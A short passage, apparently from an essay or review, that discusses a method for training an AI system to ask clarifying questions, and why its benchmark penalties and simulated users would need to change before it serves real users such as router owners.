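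These tasks involve travel preferences, customer service and incomplete questions, not hardware revisions or the laws of different countries. The controller also chooses what to ask about from a short list. That could work well for variants, since a developer could list the software version, device revision and country.

Two features of the training would need to change for real users. The method penalizes a question only where the benchmark sets a penalty, so elsewhere any predicted improvement is enough to justify interrupting the user. It also requires the same user to repeat the same conversation many times, which is why Huang and colleagues used simulated users. If a simulated router owner always knows the hardware version, training would reward "Which hardware version do you have?" as highly as a question that also explains where to find the label.
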